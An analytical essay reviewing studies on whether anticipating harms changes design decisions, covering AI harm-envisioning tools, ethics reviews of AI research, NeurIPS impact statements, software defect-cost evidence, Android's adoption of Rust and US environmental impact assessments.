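Nearly all of these experiments used lists that people made or confidence ratings that they gave during a single session. These results cover only part of the first of the three levels of effect, more harms foreseen. Wang and colleagues tested people immediately after they had used Farsight and say that a longer study would be needed to find out whether the effect lasts. Except in the torpedo study, the researchers had no record of later events to check the lists against, so they could not tell whether an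 extra harm on a list would have hurt thousands of people or would never have happened.

When given a maths tutor to assess, Farsight, a tool that suggests possible harms, sometimes suggested that scammers would use the tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this interesting and others unrealistic. A team that takes it seriously has less time to consider whether the tutor might teach children wrong answers. Ranking the harms should help, but experienced raters barely agreed on which were likely or severe, and there is no obvious reason to expect a project team to agree more.

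A long list of harms can also discourage people. Farsight did not tell users what to do about the harms it showed them. One participant felt scared and overwhelmed by how many there were, and another warned that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it up on the exercise instead of on something more effective. Others suggested remedies without being asked, such as human reviewers, an appeal process or more varied examples of toxic text. One said that seeing so many harms would make them reconsider whether to develop the feature. But the researchers had supplied the feature, so no participant had to make that decision.

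## Whether foreseeing harm changes what is built

Bednar (2023), in *Bridging ethics and technology design*, tested whether people who have listed a product's harms still want to go ahead with it. After making the roadmap, and again after using each theory, the 71 students from the study of ethical theories had to say whether they would invest in the product.

### Would the students invest?

Bednar concludes that the students were biased in favour of new technology and largely ignored their own critical arguments. The figures show this for the telemedicine platform, but much less clearly for the bike courier app and the smart teddy bear.

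| Product | After the roadmap | After all three theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bike courier app | About 90% for, 10% against | 50–60% for, 40–50% against |
| Smart teddy bear | About 90% for, 10% against | 50–60% for, 40–50% against |
| Telemedicine platform, original design | 72% for, 28% against | 61% for, 39% against |
| Telemedicine platform with the students' improvements | Not asked | 83% for, 17% against |

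None of the roadmaps mentioned a harm. After learning the theories, the average participant listed about ten, and the share willing to invest in the app or the bear fell by 30 to 40 percentage points. A drop this large suggests that participants did not ignore their own arguments, but some of it may have other causes. Bednar had no comparison group that answered the same question repeatedly without learning the theories, and students could guess which answer their teacher preferred after six hours of ethics lectures.

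Eighteen teams of students, almost all of them pairs, assessed the telemedicine platform. Every team found harms, but six still chose to invest at every opportunity. One of these six listed 11 harms and 8 benefits in one analysis, then justified its decision by the benefits alone. The two teams that always refused gave mostly commercial reasons, such as patients preferring to see their own doctor. The platform was a real start-up's project, and its chief executive had presented it to the class. Bednar suspects this presentation influenced the students. Students who assessed the app or the bear had only a written description.

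The students' decisions tended to match the balance of benefits and harms they had listed. Bednar measured this balance by subtracting harms from benefits and dividing by the total, so a student with 6 benefits and 3 harms scores (6 − 3) ÷ 9 = 0.33. For every product and every theory, students who wanted to invest had a higher average score than those who refused. But for telemedicine teams weighing consequences, the averages were only 0.15 and 0.13. Students who chose to invest in the bear after considering duties averaged −0.15, so on the whole they had listed more harms than benefits. It is also unclear whether the list or the decision came first, because a student who dislikes a product may write down more of its faults.

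Counting gives every harm the same weight. Suppose a teddy bear has five minor attractions and one fault: strangers can listen to the child. It scores (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67, and a student who goes by the count will invest.

The first answer was also a good predictor of the last for telemedicine, where the two agreed in 16 of 18 teams. But they agreed for only 5 of 11 students with the app and 14 of 24 with the bear.

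Bednar later gave the app to 31 new students, who each used only one theory. After the roadmap, 21 of them would invest, and after the ethical analysis only 10 would. Bednar then asked them to assume that the app included the improvements they had suggested, and 28 were willing. (The dissertation's text has 27, but the results for the three theories add up to 28.)

The most encouraging result in the dissertation is that many students first turned down a harmful design and then accepted a better one. But they didn't have to give anything up for the improvements. For example, a student who proposed accident insurance for the couriers didn't have to raise prices or delay the launch to pay for it.

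In 37 of their 54 decisions, the telemedicine teams already wanted to invest in the original design and had no refusal to reverse, which may be why improvements seemed to matter less to them. Bednar counts eight decisions in which they turned a refusal into an investment. That is 15% of all 54 decisions, but nearly half of the remaining 17. Bednar's team-by-team table shows only seven reversals, which would still be about 41% of the 17.

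### A grant that waits for answers

The students could ignore a harm without losing anything. Researchers at Stanford University who want money for an AI project from the university's AI institute must first explain what they will do about the project's possible harms.

US universities have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research. Under federal policy, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying research findings, and many boards decline to review AI projects that don't directly involve human subjects. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe the review they created to fill this gap in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

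Researchers submit a statement of a page or more with their grant proposal. In the first part they describe the risks to society, groups within it and the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles that people in their field should follow to reduce these risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The second part became a firm requirement after early applicants named risks and then argued the risks were unlikely.

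The funder first selects proposals on scientific merit. At least two professors then read each one, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It lets some through with comments and requires the applicants behind the others to reply, sometimes more than once. It then makes a recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision but doesn't release any money until the review is complete.

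In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. The applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones had to reply to the panel. It eventually supported all 41 proposals, so the only penalty was delay.

One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to constrain the design by building the tutors for rooms with a teacher present and testing them with diverse groups of pupils.

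A project on sensing stress at work ended with a weaker promise. The researchers knew that an oppressive employer could use the technology for surveillance, but their first replies dealt mainly with protecting data. They finally promised to explain their design's privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper they published, but an employer who buys a later version doesn't have to read those papers.

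### What the researchers said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects and received 26 answers, covering 23 projects. Fifteen of the 26, or 58%, agreed that the review had influenced their design, five of them only "somewhat". The later journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% interval of 37% to 77% for that share. All 26 were willing to submit future projects for review, though about eight would do so only if they had to.

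The interviews give a lower figure. Of 16 researchers, four could name something concrete they had changed, and one of these had rewritten the project's main research question to be about privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the project had already collected, which is a good reason to hold the review early. Four out of 16 is probably closer to the share of designs that had changed by then, because interviewees who have to name a change can't simply agree out of politeness that there was one.

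Both figures are self-reported. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had not gone through the review, and research plans change for many reasons after the proposal. Some applicants told Bernstein and colleagues that they had chosen this grant because of the review, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics. If the leaders of the 12 projects that did not respond had all felt no influence, the share reporting influence would be 15 out of 38, or 39%.

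Researchers mainly complained that they wanted more help, although Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. One engineer found it very difficult to identify flaws in their own story with only a general prompt.

The organisers responded with a more detailed template, which includes common concerns, examples and questions such as whose interests a project leaves out. In comments to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reports results from five years and over 160 proposals, which received more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%.

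One team realised from the template's examples that its software for predicting whether chemicals are toxic could help someone invent poisons. The team promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the software, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel. The panel then began work on a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

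Stanford HAI also argues that a compulsory review reaches researchers who would never volunteer for one. But it doesn't report how many designs were changed or rejected, so the evidence on that point still comes from the first year. There is also no evidence yet that the review can handle many more proposals. In 2021 David Magnus, one of its founders, called scale the biggest challenge and contrasted 35 or 40 proposals with 400 or 4,000. The review has averaged a little over 30 AI proposals a year, which is still at the lower end.

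### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, asked researchers about harm at the end of a project. From 2020 it required every submitted paper to have a section on the work's broader impact, including possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". Reviewers checked the section but could not reject a paper because of it alone, though they could flag the paper for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers sent ethics advisers 13 of the flagged papers that were strong enough to accept on technical grounds. Four were rejected, and seven were accepted on condition that the researchers revised the section or removed problematic data.

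The advisers' involvement had consequences for 11 of 13 papers. Removing a dataset changes what other people can build with the research, though, while revising a section changes only the text. Nearly everyone else only had to write a statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 statements that year, and *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examines 300 closely. Researchers wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, and differed in how specific and how certain they were. They had little official guidance, and those doing theoretical work could say they foresaw no impact.

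*Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) draws on a later study of such statements and reports that computer scientists may name harms but rarely discuss how to mitigate them. This isn't surprising, since researchers write the statements after the experiments are over. The statements can show what researchers thought worth mentioning, but not whether they would have done different research if someone had asked them about harms a year earlier.

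*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) notes that NeurIPS later replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that offers more guidance. A checklist is easier to complete well, but researchers who fill it in when they submit a paper are still too late to choose a different project.

### "That's important, but"

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. All 20 said researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work cause some. None looked for these consequences proactively, but they thought about them when a grant application, a review board or a conference required it.

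Many researchers left the task of anticipating harm to someone else or saw little need for it. Some relied on the institutional review board, although its rules exclude wider effects on society from review. Others thought that research with good intentions was unlikely to do harm, or that their work was too far from a finished product. Students relied on their supervisors to notice problems, while several professors thought students had learned enough in ethics courses.

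The researchers were much quicker to react to consequences that had already happened. Thirteen described how such an experience had affected later decisions. Three ended a project or gave up an idea, and others changed direction or brought in experts. One changed research topics after people on Reddit raised an issue with a project that hadn't occurred to the researcher.

Developers of commercial products also think about harm, but mostly harm to the product. In interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), people who build software on existing AI models took "AI safety" to mean concrete failures such as invented answers, leaked data, bias and unreliability.

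For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that use tools and take several steps on their own to reach a goal. Each developer ranked five risks and explained the order. They prioritised risks that could make the agent do its job badly (14 developers), put users off (13), cause serious failures in use (12) or break the law (11). Job losses and other wider effects got less attention. One developer had postponed dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map".

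Knowing about a risk often wasn't enough to change what was built. Twenty-two developers said safeguards added engineering work, 15 said some risks belonged to another team, and nine were short of time. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw, but fixing the flaw was "not a priority" for the team that built the tool.

The developers did change designs, however. Some made the agent ask for confirmation before a dangerous step such as deleting data, and one replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps. These changes often removed what made the agent attractive. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on these risks, so other teams may well do less.

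### Who can say no

Perhaps foreseeing harm changes a design when someone outside the team can withhold something the team needs. This would explain why the researchers in Do and colleagues' study considered consequences only when a funder, a board or a conference required it, and why IBM's developers paid attention to customers and regulators. It would also explain the 11 NeurIPS papers.

The Stanford survey gives this explanation less support. Four of the six respondents who had to reply to the panel said the review had influenced their design (67%), compared with 11 of the 20 who did not have to reply (55%). If one of those four had answered differently, the first figure would have been 50%. Having a grant held up may therefore make little difference, but all 26 respondents had written their statements knowing that it could happen. One engineer's team seemed more concerned about its reputation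 than about money. It decided to spend two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel.

The panel also gave advice, and on 26 of the 35 small projects it raised risks that the researchers had missed. Such advice can change a design even if the adviser has no power over the grant. Stanford could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of withholding the money by advising every project in the same way but releasing a randomly chosen half of the grants immediately. If the designs in both groups had changed equally a year later, the university could drop the delay.

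What the outsider wants also matters. One of Do and colleagues' interviewees had worked on a computer vision project that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people", and said this was partly why the funders were paying for it. The funders could have withheld the money but had no reason to. IBM's customers similarly ask what happens to their own ID numbers, but a clerk who loses a job to the agent isn't a customer and so has nothing to withhold.

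The person with the power can also be an insider. One doctoral student told Do and colleagues that a supervisor had turned down the student's idea because people could misuse it. This is a single anecdote, but it is one of the few cases here in which somebody foresaw a harm and the project never began. The supervisor had the authority to refuse, and the student had not yet spent years on the work.

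In the invented city, the council has this authority until it signs the contract for the fraud model. But it also hopes to save money, so it may treat a list of harms much as the telemedicine teams did. A separate panel that includes people who have claimed welfare could have the right to delay the contract until the supplier answers its questions.

Katzman and colleagues recommend that a team plan how it will respond before it starts looking for harms. The council could decide at the outset, for example, to drop the project if the supplier's tests show that the model wrongly selects immigrants twice as often as other applicants. If it waits for the results, officials who already want the model can find a benefit that seems to outweigh the harm.

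## What engineering records show about acting early

A council asked to pay for an upfront analysis may want to know what it would save. The usual answer is the delayed issue effect, the claim that a software problem costs much more to fix the longer it stays in the system. People can check this claim against engineers' records of how long repairs take and how many security flaws they find.

### Where the factor of 30 comes from

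Bliss and colleagues' figure of a 30-fold rise in cost after release, which they repeat from earlier work, also appears in the Computing Community Consortium's blog post *Addressing Harms Through Design* (2024). The post cites a report under Gregory Tassey's name. That report is NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), which the research institute RTI prepared for Tassey.

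RTI's report includes a table, with "Example Only" in its title, in which an early mistake costs 1 unit to fix if the team finds it at once, 10 units if the team finds it while testing the whole system, and 30 units after release. RTI used the table to explain a calculation and then asked software companies for real figures, which were lower.

| Mistake made while setting requirements | Cost if found at once | Cost if found after release | Ratio |
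|---|---|---|---|
| RTI's example | 1 unit | 30 units | 30 |
| Makers of design software for car and aircraft companies | 2 hours | 10 hours | 5 |
| Makers of software for financial services | 1.2 hours | 18.7 hours | 15.6 |

These figures are not very solid either. The ratio of 5 is based on four interviews at three companies, and many of the companies RTI approached didn't track this data. The financial services figures also include an impossible average. NIST gives average repair times from 1.2 to 15.3 hours, depending on when somebody finds the mistake, but an overall average of 17.4 hours.

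Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published figures in 1976, reprinted by NIST, in which a mistake that costs 0.2 units to fix while the team is setting requirements costs 15 units at installation, 75 times as much. His 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, combined data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs into a curve in which the cost of fixing a mistake rises about 100-fold before delivery. The curve for small projects was flatter.

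Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation they found to Boehm's book or his related work. The companies' original data points are not available, and it is unclear whether some of the costs were working hours or money. A 2004 NASA report gave nine references to studies of the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Four of the others were fictitious examples.

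Software engineers still believe that delayed issues are harder to resolve. In a small survey by Menzies and colleagues, working programmers agreed more strongly with one version of this claim than with any of the ten other rules of thumb listed. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, a review of their study, Wilson (2021) admits to teaching Boehm's curve for over twenty years. Wilson also checked four undergraduate textbooks, and all of them taught it.

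### 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the effect on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The projects, mostly in the United States or Mexico, included banking systems, web shops and medical devices. The typical project had six people and lasted two months.

The developers timed their work to the minute, leaving out interruptions. For each mistake, they recorded the project stage in which they made it and the stage in which they removed it. The delay was the gap between those stages. To measure effort, the researchers divided the total working time spent on a review or test by the number of mistakes it dealt with. If three people spend half an hour on a review and deal with nine mistakes, the effort is 90 ÷ 9 = 10 minutes per mistake. This includes the time spent finding mistakes as well as fixing them.

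The table gives the median number of minutes per mistake. Unit tests check single parts of a program, integration tests check parts together, and system tests check the whole.

| Where the mistake was made | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effort to fix a mistake did not rise consistently or substantially with delay, and their results do not resemble Boehm's curve. The only statistically significant increase was for mistakes from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in a unit test. The slowest repairs did not show a steep rise either.

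In the first row of the table, though, mistakes in the requirements took about two and a half times as long to deal with in integration tests as in the first review. Repair times varied so much that this difference could be chance, but it could also be real, because the researchers set a strict test for counting a difference. Their data make a 30-fold rise before delivery very unlikely in projects like these, but don't rule out a doubling. An upfront analysis mostly looks for mistakes in requirements and design, so the first two rows are the ones that matter here.

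Every project also used the same method, the Team Software Process. Developers check their own work against a list of mistakes they tend to make, colleagues inspect it, and a coach reviews the records. Two of the study's authors worked for the institute that developed this method, and they describe it as a way to keep better records of a project without changing the project much. But the teams removed 44% of their mistakes before they started coding, so perhaps they had few difficult ones left to find later. In that case the flat figures would result from acting early, and a less careful team might still find that mistakes take more effort to fix later.

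The records also stop before delivery, while the factor of 30 concerns repairs after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported huge increases even before delivery, which should have shown up in their own data. That is a good argument against Boehm's curve, but release can add further costs. Derek Jones points out in the comments on his Shape of Code post *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* that customers may have to send back a device that has no suitable connection for updates.

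Other records suggest that repair time rises modestly the later a mistake is found. Jones plotted 7,000 mistakes from one safety-critical project and found that repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of stages between making a mistake and finding it. At that rate, a mistake found four stages later would take about twice as long to fix as one found one stage later. In NASA data that Menzies and colleagues cite, some non-critical mistakes took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in a project.

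Royce's study of a missile defence system with a million lines of code found that changes to the design, including the architecture, took about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests. This suggests that a system's basic structure is harder to change than its details, though Royce did not compare early repairs with late ones. Participants from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that late repairs on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, but they gave no data that anyone could check.

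### When an analysis pays for itself

Even if late repairs cost more, an upfront analysis may not be worth its price. Let p be the chance that a design contains a flaw that would otherwise last until after release. Let q be the chance that the analysis finds the flaw and the team acts on it. On average, the analysis saves money if

p × q × (late cost − early cost) > cost of the analysis.

Suppose that p is 0.3, q is 0.4, an early repair costs $20,000 and the analysis costs $10,000. All these numbers are invented.

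| Late repair costs | Late cost | Average gain before paying for the analysis | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | $40,000 | $2,400 | No |
| 5 times as much | $100,000 | $9,600 | No, by $400 |
| 15 times as much | $300,000 | $33,600 | Yes |
| 30 times as much | $600,000 | $69,600 | Yes |

A manager who believes the factor of 30 will readily approve this analysis, but one who has read Menzies and colleagues may refuse. The value of q matters just as much. After Stanford's ethics review, only 4 of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. If q were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the gain at a factor of 30 would fall from $69,600 to $17,400. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a team pays to change a design that would have caused no harm.

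Jones also complains that people who promise savings from early detection overlook the cost of detection itself. Some people won't read a requirements document but will try out working software, so the same mistake may be cheaper to find later.

All of this counts only the cost of repairs, which is a poor measure of harm to people. Suppose the invented city's fraud model has a flaw that delays payments to honest families for months, and that correcting it late costs only twice as much as correcting it early. The analysis costs $10,000 and saves $2,400 in repairs on average, for a net loss of $7,600. Suppose also that one family a month loses its home because of the flaw, and that officials take ten months to notice. The analysis has a 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% chance of preventing all ten evictions, so on average it prevents 1.2 of them, at a net cost of about $6,300 each.

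Many councils would consider that cheap. A supplier that pays for repairs but not for evictions would only lose $7,600, so it would have no financial reason to do the analysis. The council could put a price on a lost home and add it to the late cost, but the result would depend mostly on that price.

Good monitoring weakens the case for the analysis. If officials noticed the flaw after one month, only one family would lose its home, and the analysis would cost about $63,000 per eviction prevented. Monitoring can't help where the first failure is a disaster, as it could be with a system that controls a chemical plant.

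### Designing security flaws out

Computer security has better records of what happens after release, because companies publish many of the flaws they fix. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, quoted by the Computing Community Consortium, James P. Anderson warned that unless designers build security into a system from the beginning, "there are no simple measures to later make it secure". Companies mostly continued to patch flaws after release, as Microsoft has done for years on its regular "Patch Tuesday".

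Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle makes security part of a product's design, coding and testing. Because the process combines so many steps, even a clear fall in security flaws wouldn't show how much the design work had contributed. Android, Google's operating system for phones, is a better case because the choice of programming languages for new code stands out as a single early decision.

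In older languages such as C and C++, programmers must manage memory carefully. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters and an attacker sends it 150. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra 50 may overwrite neighbouring data, and the attacker may be able to take control of the phone. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent most such mistakes. In safety engineering terms, Google was removing a hazard before guarding against it.

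Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code unchanged. According to Google (2024), memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's known vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

This worked even though most of the code was still in the older languages. Google attributes this to people gradually finding and fixing the flaws in old code. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average, and the chance of finding it stays the same from year to year, the share left after t years is e^(−t/2.5). After five years that is e^(−2), or about 14%, so five-year-old code has roughly a seventh as many flaws as new code, and rewriting it would remove relatively few. Most flaws come from new code, and a safer language prevents most of them.

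Android needed both prevention and late repair. Critics of penetrate-and-patch are right that patching alone doesn't stop new flaws, but if Google had switched programming languages and stopped fixing the old code, the old flaws would still be there.

Vander Stoep also reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, which developers fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, and researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Even if people had found only a tenth of the Rust flaws so far, the rate would be 2 per million lines, still 500 times lower.

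The one Rust flaw was in image-handling software. Another Android protection, which placed inaccessible areas around the reserved memory, would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. Google had kept such protections even after removing most of the hazard.

Rust, the safer language, may also have saved work. Developers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and they undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, made by largely overlapping groups of developers. But nobody assigned the languages at random, so developers may have used Rust for easier work. If the saving is real, acting early takes less work from the start, apart from training people and adapting their tools, so the formula hardly matters for this decision.

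### Counting flaws

Google reports that the number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell along with their share of all flaws, reaching a projected 36 in 2024. The number rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many flaws of all kinds. The number matters because the share can fall without making anyone safer. Suppose an operating system has 100 known flaws, 76 of them in memory safety. If the number of other flaws rises from 24 to 240 and the memory-safety flaws stay at 76, their share drops to 24%.

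The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look. Google fixed 25 Android flaws in October (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*). Android can't have become nearly nine times less secure in a month. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, describes Google's analysis of how AI is changing the search for flaws, which found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

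The most prominent November flaw, a memory-safety bug in a C++ file, could let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner touching anything. If AI tools now find many more such flaws in Android's old code, the yearly percentage may rise again, even though developers are making fewer of these mistakes. It would be fairer to count flaws by the year developers wrote the faulty code, and to wait a few years before comparing.

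Google was also making its older code safer at the same time, and it thinks this may be why the results were better than its simulation had predicted. It had no parallel version of Android that kept using C++ for new code to compare against. Google instead compares its share with an industry norm of 70%, but that norm comes from other products with different histories. A similar operating system whose developers hadn't switched languages would be a better comparison.

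The figures come from the company that made the decision, and Vander Stoep argues openly for Rust. Outsiders can check some of the figures because Google publishes a monthly bulletin of Android's flaws, but the time Google's developers spend reviewing each other's work would be harder to check.

The records also count flaws, not the people harmed by them. When Google published the 216 flaws in November 2026, it did not report that anyone had used them in an attack. Google says that attackers exploit memory-safety flaws more often than other kinds and that the damage tends to be worse, so fewer of these flaws probably means fewer victims.

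Even so, this is stronger evidence than a longer list of harms from a workshop, because developers changed what they built and a dangerous kind of mistake became much rarer in the product. They could do this because years of patching had shown them which mistake to prevent and a programming language that prevents it already existed, but no programming language can keep a fraud model from giving an honest applicant a high fraud score.

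## What older impact assessments achieved

Android's developers chose to prevent memory flaws, but since January 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their plans before acting. Most other countries now have similar laws, and the American studies are the longest record of assessments required by law. Privacy laws later introduced their own assessments, but the record of these is shorter and much less public.

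### The American procedure

NEPA applies to projects that a federal agency carries out, pays for or has to approve, such as a private pipeline that needs a federal permit. Manitius, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, describe three levels of review. An agency can exclude a whole category of actions that normally do little damage, and then needs only days or weeks to process each one. If it expects no significant effects, or doesn't know, it writes an environmental assessment, for which it has a year. Projects with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement. About 95% of decisions fall under an exclusion and less than 1% need a full statement, according to estimates cited by Ruple, Tanana and Williams (2020), in *Does NEPA Help or Harm ESA Critical Habitat Designations?*

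For a full statement, the agency first asks the public which effects it should study. It then publishes a draft that compares several alternatives, including doing nothing, and identifies the one it prefers. People typically have 45 days to comment on the draft (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019, *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*). The agency responds to the comments in the final statement, then usually waits another 30 days before announcing its decision.

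Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency has to take a "hard look" at the environmental damage a project could do, but it may still choose the most damaging alternative. Opponents can use NEPA to challenge a poor study in court, but not to challenge a poor decision. The law relies on the hope that officials will choose differently once they have seen the likely harm.

Under a law like this, the invented city would publish a draft comparing its fraud model with a better application form and with the caseworkers' current method. It would have to answer comments from welfare applicants before signing a contract, but it could still buy the model.

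### Predictions compared with events

An impact statement contains many predictions, and a few researchers have checked them after construction. The table compares three of these audits.

| Audit | What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | 239 forecasts from 29 statements | 30% were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague |
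| United Kingdom, 2000 | 865 predictions from 28 projects | 56% were testable, and 79% of those were accurate or nearly accurate |
| Australia, 1991 | Only predictions with numbers that could be tested | The average accuracy was 44% |

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) confirmed only 383 of the 865 British predictions, or 44%, although their result looks the best. They could not test 377 of them. The Australian auditors left out vague statements from the start, and the remaining predictions did badly. A forecast that a road "may cause some increase in noise" is hard to get wrong, but gives an official little reason to move the road.

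The American auditors found few forecasts that were plainly wrong and even fewer unanticipated effects. This is encouraging for upfront analysis because it suggests that the teams mostly knew what kinds of harm to expect. They were much worse at predicting how large the harm would be.

In Australia, assessors' predictions were less accurate when they underestimated the damage. Accuracy averaged 33% when the damage was worse than predicted and 53% when it was as predicted or milder. If the overall accuracy of 44% is a plain average of all the predictions, the assessors underestimated the damage in about 45% of cases.

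The Conversation's *1 in 5 fossil fuel projects overshoot their original estimations for emissions* describes newer Australian figures on greenhouse gases from the Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group. The group found that some projects emitted up to 20 times their estimate in some years. About two in three projects missed their estimates by more than 25%, some by emitting less than expected. A company that wants approval has a reason to underestimate its emissions, just as the supplier has a reason to promise the city a 70% success rate.

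Even an accurate prediction doesn't show that an assessment did any good. If a statement predicts that a dam will kill most of the salmon in a river, and it does, an auditor will rate the prediction as accurate. If the engineers read the prediction and add a fish ladder that works, the prediction will be wrong even though the assessment helped. Because audits only check whether people foresaw harm, other studies are needed to find out whether they acted on it.

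### Whether projects changed

Agencies often change their plans after the public has commented on a draft. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements from 22 years. In 69 of them (64%), the agency changed the alternatives it was considering and cited public comments as the reason. In 45, it changed its plans for reducing damage for the same reason. Overall, 62% of the statements showed a substantive change to the decision. That is slightly less than the share for alternatives alone, so the two counts presumably use different definitions.

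Large changes were rarer. Stava and colleagues report that agencies selected a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104 statements (20%), but they also give a figure of 11%. By either figure, most agencies kept the plan they had preferred in the draft and adjusted it.

These figures depend on the agencies' own accounts of their reasons. An agency that might have to defend its statement in court benefits from appearing to have listened, so it may credit the public with a change its engineers already wanted.

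Ulibarri and colleagues used a different method and got a less favourable result. They trained a program to sort the sentences in the draft and final impact statements for 27 water and energy projects in California by subject, such as water, air, habitat or climate. If an agency had taken comments about fish seriously, a larger share of the final statement than of the draft should have been about fish. They found no substantive shift in emphasis, although the median length of the statements rose from 475 pages to 520.

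The two results are compatible. Suppose an agency moves a power line three kilometres to avoid a nesting site. Stava and colleagues would count this as a change, but the share of sentences about wildlife would stay about the same. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how much attention a subject received, not how deeply the agency dealt with it. Neither method measures how much damage a change prevented.

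Some changes happen before there is a draft to compare. *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom*, an account of how the law works in practice, describes a "tourniquet" effect. If only one or two kinds of damage would make a full statement necessary, the developer can avoid the statement by redesigning the project to prevent that damage. For example, a builder might move a car park off a wetland. Such redesigns could be one of the law's largest benefits, but researchers who count full statements would miss them. The chance to avoid a statement could also tempt a developer to understate the damage.

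Ulibarri and colleagues studied only projects that had reached a final statement, and Wood and colleagues studied only projects with planning permission. Both samples therefore also leave out any project that a developer abandoned after seeing the first results, so the studies can't show how often an assessment stops a project.

The written statement may also matter less than the work of producing it. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Hansen and colleagues, in which the document had little effect on final decisions but the working group formed to prepare it did influence them. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking* (2025) suggests this could happen because an agency full of civil engineers has to hire fisheries biologists to study its dams, and the biologists bring different priorities. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it would apply to the invented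 city, which might gain more from employing a former welfare adviser than from commissioning another report.

### Habitat rules with and without a review

Conflicting rulings by two American courts accidentally created a better comparison. The government has to designate "critical habitat" for endangered species, and federal agencies may not destroy it. In 1995 one federal appeals court ruled that these designations didn't need a NEPA review, and in 1996 another ruled that they did. For years afterwards, designations went through review in some states but not in others.

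Ruple and colleagues compared how long the government took to turn a proposed habitat rule into a final one between 1999 and 2017.

| | With a NEPA review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 36 | 571 |
| Average time | 596 days | 689 days |
| Median time | 383 days | 413 days |

The reviewed rules were completed faster, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They also changed slightly less in size between proposal and final version. Ruple and colleagues suggest that agencies had analysed these rules more carefully before proposing them, so less remained to correct. The same result would appear if the reviews had made no difference to the agencies' plans, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

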